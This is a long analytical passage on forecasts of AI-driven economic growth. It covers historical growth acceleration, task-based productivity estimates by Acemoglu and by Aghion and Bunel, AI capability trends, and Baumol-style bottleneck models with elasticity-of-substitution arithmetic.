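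In the Asterisk debate, the economist Matt Clancy used round numbers to show how a century of automation could leave growth at 2 percent. He assumed that invention requires many different tasks, all of them necessary, and that each takes 1 percent more hours every year because ideas are getting harder to find. If machines also take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, the people freed from those tasks can supply the extra hours that the remaining tasks need.

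If something like this happened, a forecaster can learn little from the trend about how much any one technology added to growth. AI could add a percentage point and leave growth at 2 percent, if growth would otherwise have fallen to 1 percent. Chad Jones describes the idea that AI only maintains the old rate as pessimistic but possible.

On this reading, the trend also looks less likely to continue. Davidson thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that steady growth came from a growing population, which supplied more and more researchers. The United Nations expects population growth to slow considerably this century, and that would pull economic growth below 2 percent. Clancy's arithmetic also doesn't require the two rates to match. If machines took over 5 percent of research tasks a year, economic growth would speed up.

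Still, a balance that has lasted 150 years needs an explanation, and if some mechanism restores it whenever growth speeds up, the same mechanism should limit AI's effect on growth. The economist Pietro Peretto proposed one in 2020, in which new firms enter when research is profitable, dividing research spending among more firms. Davidson gives this some weight but doubts it, because the number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, whereas many markets have become more concentrated. Most other theories produce steady growth only if some quantity has exactly the right value. Economists have measured the trend far better than they have explained it, which is a reason for caution about assuming it will continue through a large change in how research is done.

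### The acceleration over 12,000 years

David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, put together estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, going back to 10,000 BCE. The series starts at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, for about 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and reaches $73.6 trillion in 2019. Davidson picks out the dates at which growth in this series first passed three levels:

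| Yearly growth of world output | First exceeded | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 5000 BCE | 2,300 years |
| 0.3% | 1400 | 230 years |
| 3% | Shortly after 1900 | 23 years |

The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took more than 6,000 years and the second about 500. If the pattern continued, 30 percent growth would be only decades away.

The usual explanation is a feedback loop between population and ideas. Chad Jones (2024) explains in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that a thousand workers need a thousand computers, but one new idea can make any number of people more productive. A larger population has more inventors, so it produces more ideas. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so a better way to grow wheat mostly led to a larger population that was about as poor as before, and the additional people then came up with new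 ideas.

In Roodman's example, an economy has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Twice the labor, capital and skills would produce twice as much with the old technology, and the better technology doubles that again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input grows by 4 units, from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36. Output grows by a factor of 4 in the first generation, 9 in the second and 49 in the third.

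A short equation describes growth of this kind:

growth rate = s × yᴮ

Here y is the size of the economy and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is steady, and if B is positive, growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) estimates B at about 0.55, which means each doubling of world output raises the growth rate by 46 percent.

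With any positive B, output becomes infinite on a definite date. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the equation to world population in 1960 and jokingly dated the end to Friday, November 13, 2026. Population growth has instead fallen by half since its peak in 1968. Roodman added random shocks to the equation and got a median date of 2047 for world output to become infinite. He takes this result as a sign that growth could rise a great deal or that the economy could collapse, not as a literal forecast. According to Davidson, the same model puts the first year of 30 percent growth at 2043, with an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065.

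In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer supported the loop with evidence that doesn't depend on extending a curve. He compared five regions that had developed in isolation and found that their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in exactly the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE. Chance alone would produce that match one time in 120. Davidson mentions another possible cause, that Eurasia had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia did.

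Robin Hanson, also an economist, described the acceleration in 2000 without using this loop. In Hanson's model, world output is the sum of several processes that each grow at a steady rate. The faster ones start out tiny and come to dominate output one after another, which produces the toolmaking, farming and industrial eras. Hanson projected that in the next era the economy would double in a matter of days.

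### Why growth stopped accelerating

From about 1880, families in the richer countries had fewer children even as their incomes rose. Other regions followed, and births per woman worldwide fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. Parents spent more of their money on each child's education. Extra output now made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous, which broke the loop. Davidson argues that growth should then have stopped accelerating, and income per person in the leading economies has indeed grown at a roughly constant rate since about 1900.

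The theory thus accounts for both records, so a technologist can accept it without disputing the 2 percent trend. A competing explanation for the end of the acceleration is that new ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. Davidson thinks falling birth rates mattered more, because in several growth models they would have ended the acceleration by themselves, but he is not certain.

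AI might restore the loop because an economy can turn output directly into more AI workers. A company with more revenue can buy more chips the same year, but greater wealth doesn't shorten the roughly twenty years it takes a child to become a researcher. At the Stanford seminar, Besiroglu said that a data-center chip costing about $50,000 performs roughly as many operations per second as a human brain. If software used the chip as efficiently as the brain uses its cells, the chip could earn back its price within a year, and the number of AI workers could double annually.

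Restoring the loop requires AI that can replace people at nearly all work, including research, and Davidson says these long-run models should not be trusted unless such AI is developed. Electricity and computers replaced people at far less of their work. The long record therefore supports, at most, a forecast that growth will accelerate if such AI is developed. Formal models of AI doing research are needed to estimate how strong the restored loop would be.

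### How good the long record is

Much of the early data is guesswork. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures Roodman uses, wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Roodman adopts error ranges of plus or minus 100 percent for 10,000 BCE, 75 percent for the year 1 and 25 percent for 1700. He also found that one published estimate of prehistoric population, half a million people, should have been nearly ten million based on the inputs used to calculate it.

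The income figures are less reliable, because for most dates before 1500 Roodman had to assume that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows average income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that Europeans who survived the Black Death became better off.

These errors may matter less than they seem to. When Roodman reran the model with all the early figures lowered or raised in line with their error ranges, the predicted date of infinite output ranged only from 2043 to 2050. But shifting every figure in the same direction doesn't change the general shape of the curve, which is what critics dispute.

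Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution but finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single jump from slow to fast growth fits the data at least as well as a long acceleration does. Roodman's own tests give this view some support. He fitted his model to data up to 1700 and simulated what might come next, and actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. Output was unexpectedly high again in 1870 and 1913, and has been unexpectedly low since 1990. By a rough calculation, an economy on course for infinite output in 2047 with a B of 0.55 should have been growing by 6.5 percent a year in 2019, but world output had grown by less than 4 percent a year since 2000.

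Roodman replied in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that what matters is whether B is above zero, since any positive value means accelerating growth. That is true in the equation, but a single jump in growth would also produce a positive estimate of B, because the world economy was small before the jump and large after it. The estimate alone can't distinguish a smooth acceleration from a single jump.

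Small choices about the data also change Roodman's results. The median date of infinite output ranges from 2041 to 2060, depending on which years he includes. When the data start in 10,000 BCE, the economy is almost certain to take off eventually in his model. Adding three older data points, which go back to 1 million BCE and which Hanson called "forty year old speculations", results in a 98 percent chance that it never does.

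All of these estimates rely on the history of one world, which contains perhaps two great accelerations, farming and industry. Roodman considered studying the continents separately but found too little data outside Eurasia. Holden Karnofsky, who draws on the acceleration to argue that this could be the most important century, calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. Economists who rely on the 2 percent trend have a similar problem, since their best evidence comes from a single country and a handful of major technologies.

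### What 30 percent growth would mean

Davidson argues that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, so another tenfold rise has a precedent. Benjamin Jones, reviewing Davidson's report in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, objects that the ratio depends on the starting point. If growth was once 0.03 percent, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was once zero, the ratio is infinite, but nobody would conclude that infinite growth is possible. History firmly establishes only that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points.

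He then calculates that at 30 percent annual growth, income would double about every 2.5 years and be roughly a thousand times higher after 25 years (more exactly, about 700 times). American income per person is now about 100 times the amount needed to avoid starvation. So in 25 years people would have to achieve ten times as much as in all of history so far, and also build and install the equipment. Owners of existing equipment and workers with existing skills would have reason to resist.

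Davidson answered by imagining two economists in 1600. One, who turns out to be right, says growth might rise tenfold again, to 3 percent. The other calls this crazy because centuries of progress would have to fit into a decade. Davidson also pointed out that until modern times most progress went into supporting more people, which doesn't show up in a comparison of incomes, and that ten years of growth at 30 percent would amount to about a century of growth at 3 percent.

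Benjamin Jones conceded that the comparison with all of history may have been overstated, and that a decade of 30 percent growth was more plausible than a longer run. A century of growth at that rate would make people about 250 billion times richer. The exchange narrowed the dispute because neither of them was defending 30 percent growth indefinitely. It also exposed a weakness in the story of the two economists. The story was chosen with the outcome known, and many people must have predicted tenfold accelerations that never came.

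### Catch-up growth in East Asia

Some countries have grown at close to 10 percent a year for long periods. Japan did so after the Second World War, and South Korea did later. China averaged 9.5 percent from 1979 to 2018, which multiplied its output about 34 times. A large economy can evidently build factories, power stations and cities, and move people into new kinds of work, several times faster than the United States does now. This weakens the objection that people and equipment cannot adjust to rapid growth, at least for rates up to about 10 percent.

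But these countries were catching up. A Chinese factory in the 1980s could buy machines that others had spent decades developing and skip the designs that had failed. The leading economies have nobody to copy, so they must invent each improvement first. Catch-up growth also runs out as the gap closes, and Japan's slowed well before China's did. If a country starts with a tenth of the leader's income and grows by 10 percent a year while the leader grows by 2 percent, it catches up in about 30 years and then depends on new inventions too.

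In the Asterisk debate, Besiroglu cited East Asia's economic booms as a reason not to dismiss double-digit growth. Clancy agreed that they made such growth more likely, but noted that nobody credits them to a sudden influx of intelligence.

If AI invented things faster than firms could adopt them, rich countries would have a stock of unused designs, as China had in 1979, and their growth would depend on how fast they could put those designs to use. The East Asian record suggests that they could then grow by about 10 percent a year. This is the low end of Amodei's forecast of 10 to 15 percent and a third of the rate that counts as explosive.

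Even 10 percent may be too high, since it comes from the most successful cases. Benjamin Jones observes that most people live in countries where consumption is a fifth to a twentieth of that in the leading countries, or even a hundredth. Better technology already exists, but weak property rights, corruption and conflict keep these countries from using it. Davidson thinks a shortage of skills also holds them back. Skilled migrants who move to poor countries earn nearly as much there as in rich ones, which suggests that skilled work is productive in poor countries too, and AI could supply more of it.

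### The limits of the historical evidence

Economies have no natural growth rate of 2 percent, since for most of history they hardly grew at all. Fifty years of computing also show that a spectacular technology need not speed up growth. For the next few years, the recent trend is a better guide than the long acceleration, because its data are good and most work still depends on people. Davidson also gives the recent trend more weight for the near future, and the long acceleration more weight for later in the century.

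Over longer periods, AI's effect on growth depends on whether it remains a tool that people use or replaces them, and history has no example of such a replacement. In the article version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Chad Jones writes that it is "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth beyond its past trend. He expects the change to be gradual because the tasks that machines do badly will slow it.

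He also bases his estimate of how gradual the change will be on history, in which roughly 2 percent of tasks a year passed from workers to machines. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disputes that estimate and predicts growth of at least 30 percent, arguing that AI will automate tasks much sooner. Growth rates since 1870 cannot settle that disagreement, which is about how many tasks AI will be able to do and when.

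## Task-by-task estimates and the AI capabilities they assume

Economists have estimated how much AI will add to growth by forecasting what share of the economy's work it will take on within ten years and how much cheaper it will make that work, then multiplying the two. Haskel and Corrado, economists at Imperial College London and Georgetown University, call this "task accounting" and describe it as the prevailing method. In the studies they cite, estimates of AI's boost to labor productivity range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year.

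The charge that economists assume weak AI is partly right, because the lowest estimates use inputs that describe the AI of 2023. Better inputs raise the estimated growth at least tenfold, but it is still far below 30 percent a year.

### Hulten's theorem

The method relies on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For small changes, a cost saving in one activity raises the whole economy's total factor productivity (TFP) by the percentage saved times the activity's share of the economy. If a country spends 2 percent of its GDP on bookkeeping and new software makes bookkeeping 10 percent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2 percent, because the country can produce everything it did before with 0.2 percent fewer resources.

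This lets a forecaster ignore almost everything else, including how tasks such as bookkeeping and truck driving depend on each other. Firms will move some bookkeepers to other work and customers will change what they buy, but small adjustments like these save almost nothing extra if firms were already producing as cheaply as they could.

### Acemoglu's four inputs

Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI in 2024. His formula is:

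TFP gain over ten years = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those where AI is profitable × labor cost saving × labor's share of costs

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists his values, which give:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

That is 0.66 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Some accounts of the paper give 0.71 percent, which comes from using 0.57 rather than 0.535 for the last input.

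The 20 percent figure comes from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated whether a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. GPT-4 was new at the time, and the raters had in mind tools that answer a request or draft a document, not tools that work alone for a day.

The 23 percent comes from Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who studied computer vision (software that interprets images) and found that American firms would save money by using it in only that share of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu got the 27 percent by averaging two trials of early chatbots, in which the gains were 40 percent for professional writing and 14 percent for customer service. He included the last input because AI saves on labor, which makes up only a little over half of the cost of the exposed work.

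The 23 percent figure is the weakest of the four. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) point out that using it for a ten-year forecast assumes AI will get no cheaper over that period. They also doubt that computer vision is a good guide to generative AI. A vision system that inspects loaves has to recover its cost in one bakery, whereas the same language model can serve both the bakery's accountant and its lawyer.

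Acemoglu thought even 0.66 percent might be too high. The trials covered tasks with a clear measure of success, and he expected smaller savings on harder tasks, which brought his estimate down to a little over 0.5 percent. Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI* gives the effect on GDP as about 1.1 percent over the decade, or 1.8 percent at most. Walsh also reports that, according to Acemoglu, the answer would change considerably if AI affected more tasks within ten years or made discoveries such as new drugs and materials.

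### Ten times as much from the same formula

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel kept Acemoglu's formula but chose other inputs from the research available in mid-2024. The table replaces his inputs with theirs one at a time.

| Input changed | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | TFP gain over ten years after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.66% |
| Share of tasks exposed | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
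| Labor cost saving | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labor's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

The result is 0.68 points a year, ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Most of the increase comes from the top two changes, which concern how much work AI can do and how much of that work firms will find worth giving to it.

Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent figure is open to dispute. It comes from a study of the abilities jobs require rather than individual tasks, and a job that relies heavily on exposed abilities still includes work that AI doesn't help with. They also assume that the share of GDP, which the study doesn't measure, is about the same. That holds if exposed work is spread fairly evenly across industries.

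The 50 percent figure has a better basis. Svanberg and colleagues projected how the profitable share would grow if AI became cheaper, and Aghion and Bunel used the projection for a 22 percent annual fall in computing costs. That rate comes from a paper co-written by Tamay Besiroglu, the head of Mechanize who has accused economists of anchoring on recent history. If costs fell by 50 percent a year, the profitable share would reach 80 percent within the decade. That change alone would raise the estimate to about 1.1 points a year, and an exposed share of 68 percent would bring it to 1.24. Their estimates range from 0.07, the same as Acemoglu's, to that 1.24.

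They also estimated AI's effect from earlier technologies instead of tasks. Growth in output per worker rose from 1.8 to 3.1 percent a year when electricity spread in Europe, and from 1.4 to 2.2 percent when computers spread in the United States. If AI does as much, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. Their task-based estimate of 0.68 points of TFP growth is in the same range, because it eventually supports about 1.1 points of growth in output per worker.

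### Penn Wharton, the OECD and Goldman Sachs

The Penn Wharton Budget Model published its estimate in September 2025, but it took the share of exposed work where AI is profitable from the same vision study. According to Cunningham's summary, it assumes that 40 percent of GDP is exposed to AI, that firms will eventually find AI profitable in 23 percent of that, and that labor savings will rise from 25 to 40 percent over several decades. Under these assumptions, AI raises GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. Its contribution to growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then shrinks. The eventual gain would more than double if the model used Aghion and Bunel's 50 percent instead of 23 percent.

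In *Miracle or Myth?*, the OECD estimate, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) assume that AI cuts costs by 30 percent on the tasks where firms use it, much as in the early trials. They add up the effects industry by industry, including indirect savings, such as lower costs for firms that hire lawyers when legal work gets cheaper. But industries that improve slowly come to make up a larger share of the economy, which reduces the overall gain. They estimate that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. A later conference version raised the range to 0.3 to 0.9, according to the abstract quoted by himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*.

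Goldman Sachs's 2023 forecast, at the top of the usual range, assumed more capable AI than Acemoglu did. But it still assumed that AI could only do tasks up to level four on a seven-point scale of difficulty, and it left out physical and outdoor work.

### What the formula leaves out

Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes, because it uses today's spending shares and large changes alter them. Suppose some work accounts for 10 percent of all costs. If it becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy gains about 1 percent however customers respond. If it becomes 99 percent cheaper, the formula gives a gain of 9.9 percent, but the true gain depends on what customers do. If they buy the same amount as before, the gain is 11 percent. If they buy so much more that the work still takes 10 percent of their spending, the gain is 58 percent, and it is larger still if they use the cheap work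 in place of other things. When the cheap work is a poor replacement for other tasks, those tasks limit output.

The formula's error is small at the scale most economists have considered. Korinek and colleagues applied both the short formula and a full model to their scenarios for 2030. In the substantial scenario, the formula gives a TFP gain of 3.2 percent and the model gives 2.9 percent. In the extreme scenario, where AI performs 30 percent of the economy's work and more than doubles productivity on it, the formula gives 14.4 percent and the model 13.4 percent. The formula becomes unreliable only when AI does most of the work, or does it at almost no cost.

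The formula also describes a one-time gain, like the one from the light bulb. Aghion and Bunel say so, and in their chart, productivity with AI rises above the old path and then runs parallel to it.

Work that nobody does today has no share of GDP, so the formula gives it no weight. If an AI system designed a cure for a disease, the formula would count only the researchers' hours it saved. The Penn Wharton group warns that its projections omit new products and improvements in quality.

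Faster research is the most important omission for this dispute because it could raise growth permanently. Aghion and Bunel mention AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and GNoME, which suggests new materials. In *Ignore the doomsayers*, Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel call the 0.68 points a lower bound because the figure leaves out faster research. The 2024 paper was more cautious. Somebody still has to make and test each proposed material, and a few companies might reduce the gains by using their control of data and computing power to keep out competitors.

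Korinek and colleagues do include research, and find that it adds little by 2030. Even in their extreme scenario, the stock of useful ideas is only 0.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. In their model, research budgets grow with GDP, ideas get harder to find, and a larger budget takes decades to have its full effect. But the model leaves out the possibility that new ideas make AI better at automating work, and they call their research result "likely a lower bound."

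### AI capabilities in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 that length was about an hour for the best models. METR's original chart showed it doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

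Two reanalyses suggest that the trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans changed the doubling time by at most 10 percent, but that the lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Progress through that range was therefore less impressive than it looked. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length, so this objection doesn't apply to the recent gains.

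AI models are also making discoveries in mathematics and writing proofs, which Acemoglu himself has praised. None of this fits the 2023 ratings, which concerned tools that help a person finish a task faster. But the formula gives proofs almost no weight, because firms and universities pay very few people to prove theorems. It gives programming more weight. If programmers' pay were 2 percent of GDP and AI made their work 80 percent cheaper, TFP would rise by 1.6 percent, more than twice what Acemoglu expected from AI in the whole economy.

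Figures on actual use also suggest that Acemoglu's estimate was too low. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of the economy's tasks and that people used it about one time in ten when doing those tasks. Field trials and data from advanced firms suggest that it cuts the cost of such work by 26 to 36 percent. With labor receiving 60 percent of income, these figures imply that AI has already raised TFP by 0.25 to 0.4 percent, around half of what Acemoglu expected over ten years. The one-in-ten figure is a rough judgment, scaled down from surveys of firms, so the comparison could be well off. But use would have to stall almost immediately for his ten-year total to hold.

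The assumed time saving per task may also be too low. An estimate based on people's conversations with Claude implies that AI cuts the time a task takes by about 80 percent. Korinek and colleagues start from the much smaller savings in the trials and let the saving grow to 55 percent by 2030 only in the extreme scenario.

### Acemoglu's defense and the limits of checkable work

Acemoglu acknowledges that AI has progressed. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*), he said a person would need their "head in the sand" to regard current AI as a "stochastic parrot," a program that merely strings together plausible words. He called the way AI does proofs "really great." But he also said the models need "a lot of detailed babysitting" and that there is little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding.

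Time spent checking AI's work lowers the saving per task, and slow adoption lowers the share of exposed tasks on which firms use AI. Neither effect depends on the exposed share being 20 percent, so Acemoglu could accept a higher share and still forecast a smaller gain than Aghion and Bunel. If 60 percent of tasks are exposed and his other inputs stay the same, the gain is 2 percent over ten years.

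Some computer scientists are cautious for similar reasons. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative but expect the pace of its effects to depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on AI capabilities. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor was also not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

Models do better at coding and mathematics than at open-ended work because of how developers train them. Developers have a model attempt a problem many times and reward the attempts that succeed, which works best when a computer can immediately check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not have sped up as much in other work. METR's results show a similar divide.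 Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Acemoglu anticipated this in 2024 when he distinguished easy tasks from hard ones. By his definition, even a proof that would challenge the best mathematicians is an easy task if a computer can check it. The distinction has held up much better than his numbers. It is a reason to expect smaller savings in management or teaching than in software, but those savings may not stay small. Models are improving at open-ended tasks too, and much ordinary office work, such as reconciling accounts, is easy enough to check.

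### Updated inputs and explosive growth

Acemoglu's and Penn Wharton's estimates are out of date, as critics often say. Critics often conflate this with the claim that the same economists would forecast explosive growth if they caught up with AI. That doesn't follow, as the table shows by putting increasingly generous inputs into the formula. The bottom two rows are illustrations, not forecasts.

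| Inputs | Exposed | Used | Saving | Labor's share | TFP gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel, median | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% | 0.68 |
| Aghion and Bunel, highest | 68% | 80% | 40% | 57% | 12.4% | 1.24 |
| AI does all office and professional work, 80% cheaper | 62% | 100% | 80% | 60% | 30% | 3.0 |
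| AI does all work, for nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 6.0 |

In the fourth row, AI takes over every task of every manager, lawyer, teacher and clerk within ten years, at a fifth of the cost. After firms have adjusted their investment, output would be about 50 percent higher than without AI, or roughly 4 extra percentage points of growth a year. That is far more than most economists forecast, but less than half what Amodei predicts. In the last row, output roughly doubles, or about 7 extra points a year.

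Annual growth depends heavily on timing. If AI delivers ten years' worth of savings in three, growth is much faster for those three years. This is how Korinek and colleagues get 15 percent growth in 2030 under their extreme scenario. AI's share of the economy's work rises from about 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to 30 percent at the start of 2030, with most of the increase coming late in the period, and a surge of investment leaves the capital stock 56 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. An economist who uses extreme inputs can therefore forecast growth in Amodei's range for a while. But in their model AI can affect at most 62 percent of tasks, so by 2030 it is doing about half of what it can ever do. The rest would sustain rapid growth for only a few more years.

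Some economists who reject Acemoglu's inputs have proposed alternatives. In Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Tyler Cowen stressed that Acemoglu's 0.71 percent was a ten-year total and called 0.71 percentage points a year "a plausible estimate." That rate is ten times Acemoglu's and about a fortieth of explosive growth. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey likewise expected growth of only 3.5 percent in the late 2040s when told to assume rapid AI progress.

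The table doesn't rule out explosive growth. Hulten's theorem fails in the case shown in the last row, because workers whose jobs AI did for free would no longer receive 60 percent of income. The formula also doesn't let extra output pay for more AI workers, or let those workers invent better AI, so it would give a modest estimate even if growth were about to explode. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, mainly objects that Acemoglu claimed to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but set aside the channels that matter most. A technologist who wants to persuade economists that growth will reach 30 percent has to argue for those channels, because better AI test scores would change only the formula's inputs.

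## Models in which slow tasks hold back growth

Task-based estimates add up what AI saves on the tasks it performs, whereas bottleneck models focus on how the remaining tasks increasingly limit output as everything else gets cheaper. An economist can therefore expect AI to improve very quickly and still forecast modest growth. The size of the forecast depends on which tasks will still need people and on the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ), which nobody has measured for AI across the whole economy.

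### The Baumol effect

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that productivity on American farms grew 3.3 percent a year from 1950 to 2021, a roughly tenfold increase. People did not eat ten times as much food, so as it became cheaper relative to incomes, households spent a smaller share of their budgets on it. Farming now makes up only about 1 percent of the economy, so doubling its productivity again would barely raise GDP.

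In the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, sectors with fast productivity growth shrink as a share of spending, so slow sectors weigh more in total growth. Baumol observed that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes as it did two centuries ago. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become expensive compared with factory goods. Suppose half of all spending goes to a sector whose productivity grows by 5 percent a year and half to one that never improves. The economy grows by 2.5 percent a year at first. Once the fast sector's share of spending has fallen to 10 percent, growth falls to 0.5 percent, even though that sector is still improving by 5 percent a year.

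Computing took longer to follow this pattern. In the late 1990s, firms' purchases of computers grew faster than prices fell, and computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent. Since 2000 that share has dropped to 3.0 percent, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. *AI and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025), a talk at the San Francisco Fed, suggests that AI may go the same way, with machines everywhere and the high pay going to whatever is still scarce.

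### What it is worth to make some tasks free

The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines whether a task's share of total spending rises or falls when the task gets cheaper. If its price falls by 1 percent relative to other tasks, people use about σ percent more of it relative to the others. Its share of spending therefore shrinks when σ is below one, because use grows by less than the price falls, and grows when σ is above one.

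The usual way to write this down is a production function in which σ is the same everywhere. Let Y be total output, Yᵢ the amount of task i, and aᵢ its importance. With k = (1 − σ)/σ, which is positive when σ is below one:

Y⁻ᵏ = a₁Y₁⁻ᵏ + a₂Y₂⁻ᵏ + … + aₙYₙ⁻ᵏ

In a competitive economy, each task's share of total cost equals its term on the right divided by Y⁻ᵏ. Now suppose AI makes an unlimited amount of some tasks available for nothing, and that those tasks account for a share s of costs today. As Yᵢ goes to infinity, Yᵢ⁻ᵏ goes to zero, so their terms vanish and the sum shrinks to (1 − s) times its old value. Solving for Y gives:

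new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

If the free tasks make up half of all costs and σ is 0.2, the exponent is −0.25 and output rises by 19 percent. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and output doubles.

| Cost share of the tasks that become free | Gain if σ = 0.2 | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% |
| 33% | 11% | 19% | 50% |
| 50% | 19% | 35% | 100% |
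| 90% | 78% | 168% | 900% |

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 1, the gain is infinite even if just one small task becomes free, because people can make do with ever less of everything else. When σ is below 1, output stays finite no matter how good machines get at their tasks.

The formula holds the amount of all other work fixed, so it ignores what happens to the people who used to do the free tasks. If AI did every accountant's job for free, some accountants would become carers or builders, and there would be more care and more houses. If all the displaced workers could do the remaining work as well as the people already doing it, the exponent would be −1/(1 − σ). Making half of the economy's tasks free would then raise output by 138 percent at σ = 0.2, instead of 19 percent. Spread over ten years, that is about 9 percent a year rather than 1.7.

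Accountants need time to retrain as electricians, so the lower figure suits the first few years. The higher figure is a ceiling for the long run, because some accountants would make poor electricians even after retraining. Neither figure is a forecast. Popular versions of the argument use the lower one.

### Chad Jones's examples

A popular example is software, which makes up about 2 percent of GDP. Chad Jones told a Stanford audience in May 2026 that an infinite amount of it would make the country just 2 percent richer. His general rule was that an infinite amount of any task raises GDP by that task's share of GDP. The rule holds only when the share is small and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5.

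His other example is cognitive work. In the journal article that Conversable Economist describes, AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. The formula gives that result only if σ is 0.2, which is also the value Bayesian Investor reports for the growth model that Jones built with Chris Tonetti. The software example uses a σ of 0.5. If it used 0.2, free software would add half a percent to GDP. If the cognitive work example used 0.5, free cognitive labor would double GDP.

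The March draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper has a third version of the example, in which cognitive labor is a third of GDP and σ is 0.3. They report a gain of 18 percent (the formula gives 19). According to Thinking Aides' *The Compounding Fail*, an earlier version of Jones's essay apparently mentioned 50 percent growth over a decade, which is what the formula gives for a third of GDP and σ = 0.5. None of these values is unreasonable, but a forecast shouldn't rely heavily on an example whose result can change from 50 percent to 19 without any new fact about AI.

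### How Jones and Tonetti measure past automation

Their growth model is a more serious attempt, because they fit it to 70 years of data. In the model, output requires a fixed list of tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. A firm hands a task to machines as soon as they become cheaper than people. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing. The benefit comes afterwards, because the task then gets cheaper as fast as machines improve.

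Growth in TFP then has two parts:

TFP growth = improvement in people and everything else + capital's share of income × (improvement in machines − improvement in people)

To use the equation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when. They had ChatGPT list essential tasks for the whole private economy and for several industries, then estimate how far firms had automated each task in each decade. In these estimates, the automated share of tasks across American business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, with machines taking over about 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

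They conclude that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. That difference, multiplied by capital's average income share of 35 percent, accounts for essentially all of the 1.2 percent annual growth in TFP. If machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken on no new tasks, at least 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared, because the two thirds of tasks not done by machines would have held back growth.

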